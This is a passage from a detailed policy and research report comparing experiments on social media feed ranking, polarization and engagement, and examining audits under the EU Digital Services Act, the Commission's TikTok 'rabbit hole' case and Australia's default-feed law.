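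Meta's experiment tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off, because its participants had already been using ranked feeds. Its results therefore don't show that ranking has no effect on people's politics. Gauthier and colleagues also found no political effect from switching the algorithm off, although they did find one from switching it on. Meta's participants may likewise have kept the accounts and opinions they had acquired earlier. This explanation also fits a study in which people who left Facebook altogether in 2018 became less polarized, since the accounts they followed there couldn't influence them once they stopped opening the app.

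This reinterpretation applies to political opinions but not to affective polarization. Switching X's algorithm on didn't change affective polarization, so the X experiment gives no reason to think Meta's study missed such an effect. The X experiment also took place on a different platform, three years after Meta's study.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues raised another objection in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). They argued that Meta made emergency changes to Facebook's ranking after the election, while the study was still running. The changes were meant to limit false claims about voter fraud, and they reduced the misinformation that the control group saw. Suppose the usual ranked feed had 12 harmful posts per 100, the emergency version 9 and the chronological feed 8. The experiment would then partly compare 9 with 8 instead of 12 with 8, and would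 underestimate the difference between a chronological feed and Facebook's normal ranking.

The objection makes the null results less informative about Facebook's normal ranking, but it doesn't show that the normal ranking changed anyone's attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could also have altered its algorithm in 2023 without telling them. Working independently prevents a company from choosing what researchers test, but the researchers may not know when the ranker changes.

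A platform could get better evidence by randomly assigning new users to a ranked or chronological feed from their first day and recording every change to the ranker. No earlier ranking has influenced which accounts new users follow, so the experiment would test the effect of switching the algorithm on without relying on people who had deliberately avoided it.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

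Switching to a chronological feed changes every part of the ranking at once. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) changed only the position of hostile political posts on X. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension. Each time a participant opened the ranked feed, the extension sent the posts to a language model and reordered them within seconds.

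The model checked each political post for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or partisan hostility, such as support for political violence or opposition to any cooperation between parties. The extension treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of these signs. About 10.6% of the posts participants saw before the intervention met this standard.

Participants' feeds were left unchanged for three days. The researchers then ran two week-long experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives these results relative to the control groups.

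| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party the day after, 0 to 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed, 0 to 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed, 0 to 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The two results for warmth are only just statistically significant, with confidence intervals of 0.2 to 4.1 and −4.8 to −0.2. But the effects were in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts are the cause, and were similar for both parties. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

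The two effects were about the same size, even though one change in exposure was four times as large as the other. The added posts may have been more hostile than usual, as ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports, or the similarity may be due to chance. Either way, an auditor can't assume that halving the number of hostile posts would have half the effect of removing them.

The researchers compare the effect on warmth, 2 points out of 100, to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between US parties. The comparison makes the effect sound large, but nobody knows whether it lasted. The effects on anger and sadness had already disappeared by the survey taken after the experiment. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the effects might fade or compound over time (*Algorithms really do create political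 polarization*).

The evidence on engagement changed between the two versions of the paper. The 2024 version reported no significant change from moving hostile posts down, although average daily sessions were 2.6% lower than in the control group (1.49 against 1.53) and the share of posts that people liked was 16% lower (4.15% against 4.96%). A regulator that allowed engagement to fall by at most 2% could not have accepted these results as proof that the ranking stayed within that limit.

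The published version found that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to ScienceBlog and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. ScienceBlog also reports that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. Both versions cover the same 1,256 people, so their findings presumably differ because of the analysis.

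The total number of likes can fall while the rate of likes per post rises. Someone who used to see 100 posts and like 5 of them might now see 85 and like 4.5, which raises the rate from 5% to 5.3%. A platform that sells advertising would probably care more about the drop in posts seen. The regulator should therefore say whether the tolerance applies to totals or rates.

### Five rankings on three platforms

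The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested alternatives for longer and on more people. Stray and colleagues recruited 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X and assigned each to one of five new rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings. A browser extension applied the same ranking approach on all three platforms between September 2024 and February 2025. An expert panel selected three of the new rankings in a competition, and the organisers chose the two that only reorder posts.

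| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that go against stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
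| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings | −0.044 |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines people's warmth towards each party with how comfortable they would be having friends from each. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and their warmth towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

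Stray and colleagues call the 1.5-point change similar to the 2.1 points in the earlier X experiment, but the 2.1 points were entirely a rise in warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 points also include a fall in warmth towards people's own party, so warmth towards opponents rose by less than 1.5 points. An auditor might not count that fall as progress.

The new rankings also raised trust in other people by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. They had no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. They also had no significant effect on news knowledge, even when they added news to people's feeds.

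The effect on polarization is significant at the 5% level, but it was one of ten primary outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, chance alone would make at least one of them significant about 40% of the time. The result is more credible because the researchers registered the pooled test in advance and all five estimates point the same way, although the estimates share a control group and so aren't independent. Only 3,739 participants answered the last survey, but the researchers found no sign that dropping out was related to which ranking participants had.

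The rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. An option is on the Pareto frontier if no alternative improves one outcome without making another worse. The increase on X is evidence that a platform can be off this frontier even after years of tuning its feed for engagement, and so could reduce harm without sacrificing something else. However, the extension recorded time only in desktop browsers, so people may have used X less on their phones.

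Users' reported experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The index covers both negative experiences and positive ones, such as learning something useful or feeling a meaningful connection, although the paper describes the change as a rise in negative experiences. The decline came mainly from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Both add posts from accounts that people don't follow, which may have displaced posts that people valued. News can also be upsetting, and posts that contradict people's expectations can be unpleasant to read.

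Under the rule, the most promising of the five rankings is Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic. It reduced polarization without a significant decline in reported experiences, and its users seem to have spent more time on X. But each user had the same ranking on all three platforms, so the experiment can't show which platform the reduction in polarization came from. Meta could argue that changing Facebook's ranking would reduce the time people spend there, while the benefit came from changing X. Researchers would have to change one platform at a time to test that argument.

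The experiment also doesn't show that demoting toxic posts is what affects polarization. Uprank Bridging alone had no significant effect, but its effect didn't differ significantly from that of the version that also demoted toxic posts.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everybody, because it would reach phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing posts, and creators would have a reason to write differently. Their blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent. Six months of data support the weaker claim that the effect can last while the new ranking stays in place.

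The Bluesky experiment described by Northwestern University gives mixed support to these hopes. After the election, people whose feed gave less weight to frequent and toxic posters reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed. But the engagement-based feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. If the feed people read barely changes their own behaviour, its indirect effects on other users may be smaller than expected. Creators could still respond to changes in their audience, which an experiment on a small share of readers can't test.

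### Ranking by what users say they want

The rankings in the Challenge reflect researchers' views of what makes a good post, but a platform could ask its users instead. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues built a "stated preference timeline" for each participant. They took the tweets already collected from the person's ranked and chronological feeds, up to twenty in all, and kept the ones the person most wanted to see. These timelines were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranked feed.

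They may also have been more one-sided. Hostility fell mostly because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on their opponents stayed about as common among political tweets. Such a feed could be more pleasant for every reader while showing each side only its own complaints about the other.

Suppose a user sees ten political posts from each side but wants only seven from their own side and three from the other. Showing only the wanted posts would raise the share of political posts from the user's own side from 50% to 70%. If the platform then predicts future preferences from those posts, or the user starts to follow the people who wrote them, the next feed could be even more one-sided.

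The timeline was also only calculated, and nobody used it as a feed. Half of its candidate posts came from Twitter's own ranker, and the analysis wasn't part of the registered plan. The analysis shows which posts such a ranking would favour, but not how long people would stay or how they would feel about the other party after a month.

Another approach lets people choose the principles behind their feeds. *Down-ranking Polarizing Content Lowers Emotional Temperature on Social Media* (Piccardi, 2025) mentions two research projects of this kind: Alexandria, a library of values, and Bonsai, a system for reordering feeds. This approach carries a similar risk. Epstein and colleagues found that people on X already tend to follow accounts that share their values, so a ranker that gave more weight to shared values could narrow their feeds further.

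Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured this risk on YouTube in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026). Using recorded viewing histories, they asked three language models to reorder the 30 videos that YouTube recommended after each video. One instruction was only to match the user's history closely. The other was to also include a wider range of topics and political views, and less conspiratorial or extreme material.

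The study reports its results as probabilities. For example, a score of 0.6 for extreme videos means that a randomly chosen extreme video has a 60% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other video. A score of 0.5 means that the ranking neither favours nor disfavours them. The main results are for right-leaning viewing histories, because the data contained fewer left-leaning ones.

| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Match the history only | Match with limits |
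|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the history's political side | 0.50 | 0.59 to 0.71 | Lower than with matching only |
| Conspiratorial or extreme | 0.48 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.24 to 0.43 |
| On the history's main topics | 0.51 | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.55 |

Matching people's tastes more closely made the recommendations more one-sided with all three models, and with two of them it also favoured conspiratorial or extreme videos. A short written instruction removed the preference for extreme videos but didn't significantly increase the variety of political views near the top of the list compared with YouTube's own order.

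Whether the limits appear to make recommendations worse depends on which ranking they are compared with. The ranking with limits matched people's topics slightly better than YouTube's order, but worse than the ranking designed only to match those topics. A company that had just built the match-only ranking could therefore report that the limits caused a loss, while an auditor who started from the existing product could report none. The rule should compare alternatives with the ranking people actually have. Otherwise, a company could make every alternative look worse by first designing a more engaging and more harmful version.

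YouTube's order is also easy to beat on relevance, since it scored close to chance and the company may be aiming for something else. Nobody watched the reordered lists, so the study can't show how they would affect viewing time. When the researchers compared the model's labels with human judgments, only 62% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial or extreme.

A platform could try to prevent one-sided feeds by favouring posts that people on both sides value. In the Challenge, Diverse Approval did this by using GPT-4o-mini to predict how interesting each post would be to an average Democrat and an average Republican, from 1 to 5, and accepting posts that scored at least 3 with both. It didn't significantly reduce polarization, and it was the only one of the five rankings to reduce time on X. The researchers hadn't systematically checked the predictions against real people's ratings, so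 inaccurate predictions may be to blame rather than the idea itself.

### Why the results on polarization and engagement differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Affective polarization | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | No detectable change | Down |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | No detectable change | Slightly down, not significant |
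| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked | No detectable change | Up |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | 2.1 points warmer towards the other party | Less time, fewer likes |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings, pooled | Gap between parties 1.5 points narrower | Less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X |

The experiments removed very different amounts of hostile material. Going by the 2023 Twitter audit, switching to the chronological feed would remove about 27% of the tweets hostile to the other side. Piccardi and colleagues removed 91%, and warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 points. If the effect is proportional, switching feeds would raise warmth by about 2.1 × 27/91 = 0.6 points. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues had a standard error of about 1 point, so it could not have reliably detected such a change. This estimate is rough because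 the two studies defined hostility differently and the effect may not be proportional.

The null results rule out a large effect on polarization from switching between ranked and chronological feeds for a few weeks, but not a small one. For people who switched X's algorithm on, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to +0.03 standard deviations for the index of partisanship and polarization. Such an experiment could easily miss an effect the size of the Challenge's, which was 0.027, so the studies disagree less than their headlines suggest.

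A chronological feed also makes many other changes, some of which could offset one another. On X, it contained more news organisations and fewer entertainers and activists. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) reports that the researchers who moved hostile posts on X regard chronological feeds and quitting social media as blunt tests. A null result for a chronological feed is therefore weak evidence against an alternative that targets hostile posts directly.

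Some of the variation may come from differences between platforms and years. In a commentary quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker write that "what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok" and that findings from Twitter four years earlier may not apply to X.

A chronological feed reduces engagement because it doesn't use any predictions of what each user will find interesting. The new rankings in the other experiments kept most of the platform's own selection, which probably limited the loss of engagement. It is harder to explain why demoting hostile posts reduced time on X in one experiment, while people with new rankings in the Challenge spent more time on it.

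One possibility is that the Challenge's rankings made up for the posts they took away, since all five promoted or added posts that the researchers considered constructive. The earlier experiment only pushed hostile posts down. Piccardi and colleagues also admitted only people whose feeds had at least 5% political posts, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened, and people who see a lot of politics may miss hostile posts more. Their intervention lasted a week, while the Challenge ran for months, long enough for users to get used to a different feed.

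None of these explanations has been tested, and the right tolerance depends on which is correct. If the loss of time fades after a few months, a regulator that relied on a one-week trial would reject rankings that don't reduce time spent on the platform in the long run. A trial on X could assign some users to a feed that moves hostile posts down and others to a feed that also moves constructive posts up, and follow both groups for six months.

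## What auditors can see and what the law requires

Researchers could run that six-month trial with a browser extension, but they would miss what people read on their phones. X could include phones by changing its own ranker. The questions an auditor can answer depend on this kind of access, and in the European Union, who gets it now depends partly on the law.

### Six kinds of access

The table starts with the access that requires the least help from a platform.

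| Access | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public pages | Did authors write angrier posts after a ranking change? | Who saw those posts? |
| Synthetic accounts | Does the feed respond to a stated age, or to a "not interested" button? | What do real users see? |
| Data donated by users | Do volunteers' ranked feeds contain more divisive posts than a baseline? | How common is a rare kind of harmful feed among all users? |
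| Data for vetted researchers | How many harmful posts do the worst-affected users see? | What would happen under a ranking the platform has never tried? |
| Internal logs | Which weight or predictor moved a post up? | How would people react to posts the ranker has never shown them? |
| Internal experiments | Does lowering one weight change what people see and do? | Does it change how they feel about the other party, unless someone also asks them? |

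Public pages are more useful than their place in the table suggests, because researchers studying creators can use them to collect every post by a fixed panel of authors. But the pages reveal little about how many people saw a post, since one with 5,000 replies might have reached 50,000 people or 5 million.

Volunteers can donate recordings of their feeds, or files of their own data that they request from the platform. They can also answer survey questions about things that no log records. The main weakness is that there are rarely enough volunteers. If 1 user in 1,000 gets a feed dominated by posts about self-harm, a random sample of 500 volunteers would have a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of including none of these users, while a platform with 10 million users would have records of about 10,000. Volunteers also aren't a random sample, and someone in a crisis may be less likely to sign up.

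The lower rows of the table offer better evidence about causes, but the auditor has to trust the platform more. Guidehouse had to rely on Meta in this way when it reviewed Meta's housing ads using data that Meta had prepared. An auditor can reduce this reliance by combining two kinds of access. If 500 volunteers have recorded their feeds, the auditor can ask the platform for its logs of those feeds and check whether the logs and the recordings show the same posts.

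### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms, which have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

Under Article 34, these platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include harm to public debate, elections, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being, and platforms must consider how their recommender systems influence each one. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks. A regulator doesn't have to show that one group of users fares worse than another, so the law can apply to a feed that harms everyone equally.

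Article 37 makes each platform pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform publishes the report but may remove confidential information. To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars fees that depend on the result and limits the other work the auditor can do for the company, but the platform still chooses the auditor.

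Article 38 gives users the right to at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests. The platform can keep the profiled version as the default, and the alternative needn't be chronological. A feed that showed everyone in France the posts with the most replies would use no profiling, but it could still reward posts that start quarrels.

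Under Article 40, academic and other non-commercial researchers can apply to a national regulator for data that platforms don't publish, if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. They have to disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The Commission's detailed rules for this procedure took effect on 29 October 2025. The data they list as examples of what researchers might request includes the results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows two versions of a feature to different users. Outsiders could use those results to answer some causal questions, but only the ones the platform had chosen to test.

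Researchers have a separate right to access public data, and the Commission has had to enforce it. In October 2025 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok over this access, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In December it fined X €120 million for breaching the Act's transparency rules, including by obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Audits that could not fail

An auditor could confirm that a platform has written a risk assessment, appointed a committee and adopted a policy on repetitive videos without looking at any feeds. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) calls this danger "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to make their practices look legitimate while avoiding responsibility. The paper was written before the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, when the Act had no guidelines on how to conduct one. The Commission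 adopted rules on audit procedure later that year, but they don't limit how many harmful posts a feed may contain.

Meßmer and Degeling's answer is to build each audit around a risk scenario, an idea that later frameworks share. The auditor first studies the platform and decides who should take part, such as its developers, outside researchers, lawyers and representatives of the people at risk. The group then turns an abstract risk into a hypothesis that could prove false. For "mental well-being", their example names these parts:

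- **Who is affected:** a young adult in a personal crisis.
- **The harm:** excessive exposure to posts that describe or show self-harm.
- **The part of the platform involved:** the recommender system behind the timeline.
- **The wider impact:** more mental health crises among young adults.

Next, the auditor develops several ways to measure the harm, such as inspecting code or surveying users, and picks the best. For this scenario, an auditor might have 50 synthetic accounts watch sad videos to the end for three days while 50 others skip them, then count the videos about self-harm among the next 200 that each account receives. Finally, the auditor writes a report that recommends ways to reduce the harm and gives enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. Repeating the test a year later would show whether the platform's safeguards had made a difference, and running it on another platform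 would allow a comparison.

The method makes it harder to pass off an empty audit as a real one, but the outcome still depends heavily on who chooses the scenarios. One systemic risk can produce dozens, too many to test, so a platform with influence over the choice could steer the auditor towards the ones it expects to pass. The result can also depend on the measure used, as it did in the simulation of French Twitter feeds, so the group should choose the scenarios and the measure before anyone sees results. It also has to decide how much exposure is "excessive", because the scenarios don't define it.

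TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, for example, lacks specific scenarios. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) compares the assessment with Articles 34 and 35. TikTok acknowledges that seeing many similar videos can harm well-being even if each video follows its rules. But it puts this risk in a broad category with others, such as dangerous challenges, and rates the category as a whole. Severity is "Medium-High", probability is "Likely", and the remaining risk after TikTok's safeguards is "Medium". The assessment contains little about what users see after a first sad video, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme.

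TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which is meant to break up runs of similar videos. The report doesn't say how much repetition the system allows. The report supports the "Medium" rating by citing removals of videos that broke rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that the number of removals isn't evidence that dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules. TikTok could remove every forbidden video and still show someone twenty permitted videos in a row about feeling hopeless.

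### The Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok had breached the DSA. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes an alleged "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with a type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends, even when they concern sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess this risk or take effective measures against it.

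*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence. Investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

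In a press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission alleges that the last of these problems arises because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of users' requests to see less of something. For example, suppose a user watches diet videos to the end, so the next one scores 0.9, while the best video on another topic scores 0.6. If pressing "not interested" subtracts 0.2, the diet video still comes first, with 0.7. The academic audit of TikTok found that viewing had more influence than likes or follows, which makes the allegation plausible, but it didn't test the "not interested" button.

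One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is reasonable, because the Commission accuses TikTok of failing to assess and reduce a risk. It needs evidence that the risk exists and that the safeguards don't work, and accounts that use the buttons could provide this. The best evidence that viewing time is the cause would be an experiment in which TikTok removed it from the ranking for some users. The internal documents may contain something similar.

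Outsiders can't yet judge how strong the evidence is. Officials told reporters that they had to keep their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them. Readers can't tell how many accounts were involved from the figure of 20,000 videos, which could mean 400 videos on each of 50 accounts or 4,000 on each of five. Secrecy makes sense while a case is open, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the test, and Meßmer and Degeling consider repeatability essential to a good audit report.

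TikTok may have better evidence on dispersion than anyone else. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported on an internal TikTok review which showed that the company had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One member of that group was a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022, after TikTok had shown him a run of videos about sadness and suicide. His case alone can't show whether the changes would have helped him or anyone else, but comparing the whole control group with other users could show whether the changes reduced repetition. Such experiments raise an ethical problem, because a company that expects a safeguard to work is withholding it from the control group.

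TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see, as Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The company can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

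The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Removing viewing time might not be enough, because a teenager who likes every video about weight loss would still give the ranker a strong signal, and some unhappy users may explicitly ask for sad videos. TikTok would have to test the new ranking on the same scenarios before anyone could call it safer.

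Officials also described the case as a "scene setter" for the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September. The act would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. Depending on how regulators interpret "solely", Facebook might comply without changing much, because it already predicts whether users would say in a survey that a post was worth their time.

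### Australia's choice of default feed

A legislature can also regulate the feed's design directly, so that compliance doesn't depend on measuring harm. Australia's government published a draft law of this kind on 8 September 2026. According to *My feed, My Way*, by Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells, social media platforms will have to ask new and existing users whether their default feed should show personalised recommendations or posts from the accounts they follow. Parliament passed the law on 25 November, and it takes effect after 12 months (GeekRadar, *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands*, 2026).

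The government called its plan a "neutral choice", neither opt-in nor opt-out, although some reports described it as a switch to chronological feeds by default, according to Secomb in *Anika Wells' social media algorithm laws questioned*. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred a feed without algorithmic recommendations unless users asked for them. The government's announcement doesn't mention chronological order. If the final rules don't require it, a platform could limit the feed to followed accounts and still put the posts most likely to start an argument at the top.

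A design rule is much easier to check than a claim about harm. An inspector can select the feed of followed accounts, close and reopen the app twenty times, and see whether the setting has lasted. This requires no baseline, no classifier and no agreement on what counts as divisive. Platforms can still follow such a rule grudgingly. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that platforms have often said people use chronological feeds less, so they have a financial reason to make that choice unattractive. Critics of similar measures abroad complained that platforms hid the controls or kept resetting them, and an Australian minister said he expected companies to look for ways around the law (The Nightly's *Anthony Albanese social media laws spark clash*).

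A platform could follow the Australian rule without reducing the harm, because anyone who chooses personalised recommendations gets the same ranking as before. In the 2023 experiment on X, people who left the ranked feed kept following the accounts it had led them to, so the rule may matter more for new users, who can avoid the ranked feed from the start.

Besides its rules on the choice of feed, the new law requires platforms to document how they address risks and to ensure that those measures keep working. According to *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (Office of Impact Analysis, 2026), the proposal the government assessed included risk assessments, audits of certain services at the regulator's request, and stronger investigative powers. Regulators could use these powers to learn things that the rule on default feeds can't show, such as whether people who choose a feed of followed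 accounts see fewer harmful posts. Penalties can reach A$109.2 million.

### What auditors of lending have and auditors of feeds lack

Lending audits have numerical conventions, such as the four-fifths rule, and Colorado's draft for insurers went further by specifying a gap of 5 percentage points. The DSA has no equivalent. In a briefing on earlier findings about TikTok's addictive design, Slaughter and May asked what the Commission has to prove in such a case. Suppose both sides agree that dispersion cuts the number of diet videos from 20 in 100 to 12. TikTok could call a 40% reduction effective, and the Commission could reply that 12 is still too many. Without a threshold, the same measurement supports both positions. A platform could aim just below a threshold, but both sides would at least know what standard applied.

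Auditors of feeds also lack records. A lender keeps each application and the decision on it, and often a memo on the alternative models it rejected. Under the DSA, platforms must keep the supporting documents for their risk assessments for at least three years, but the Act doesn't specifically require them to keep the candidate posts and predictions used to rank a sample of feeds. Without those, an auditor can't recompute last month's ranking with a different weight on replies.

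Storing a sample would not be expensive. A platform that served a billion feeds a day and kept one in 10,000 would store 100,000 feeds a day. If each feed had 1,700 candidates and each candidate had 15 predictions, roughly the figures in X's 2025 code, the sample would contain 2.55 billion numbers, or about 10 gigabytes, a day. The harder problem would be privacy, because the sample would also reveal what individual people had read.

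Lenders are also more clearly expected than platforms to look for less harmful alternatives. Article 35 lists testing and adapting recommender systems among the measures a platform can take, but a platform doesn't have to compare several rankings and explain why it kept the current one. An auditor may therefore confirm that a platform followed its own procedures but not learn whether a ranking with fewer hostile posts would have worked about as well.

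The Commission has strong formal powers to demand internal data, order a platform to explain its algorithms and inspect its offices. But it lacks the routine of bank supervision, in which examiners return regularly and ask to see the tests. Many lenders told researchers that this supervision was the main reason they tested their models at all. The Commission mostly investigates one platform at a time, and slowly. It opened the TikTok case on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online, and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on the recommender system. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) notes that these findings were the Commission's fifth set against TikTok and that the company had not yet faced far-reaching consequences. In about the same period, X replaced its ranking system and then changed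 the value it gave replies. If a final decision required TikTok to test its algorithm regularly and give regulators the results, the Commission could catch such changes within months.
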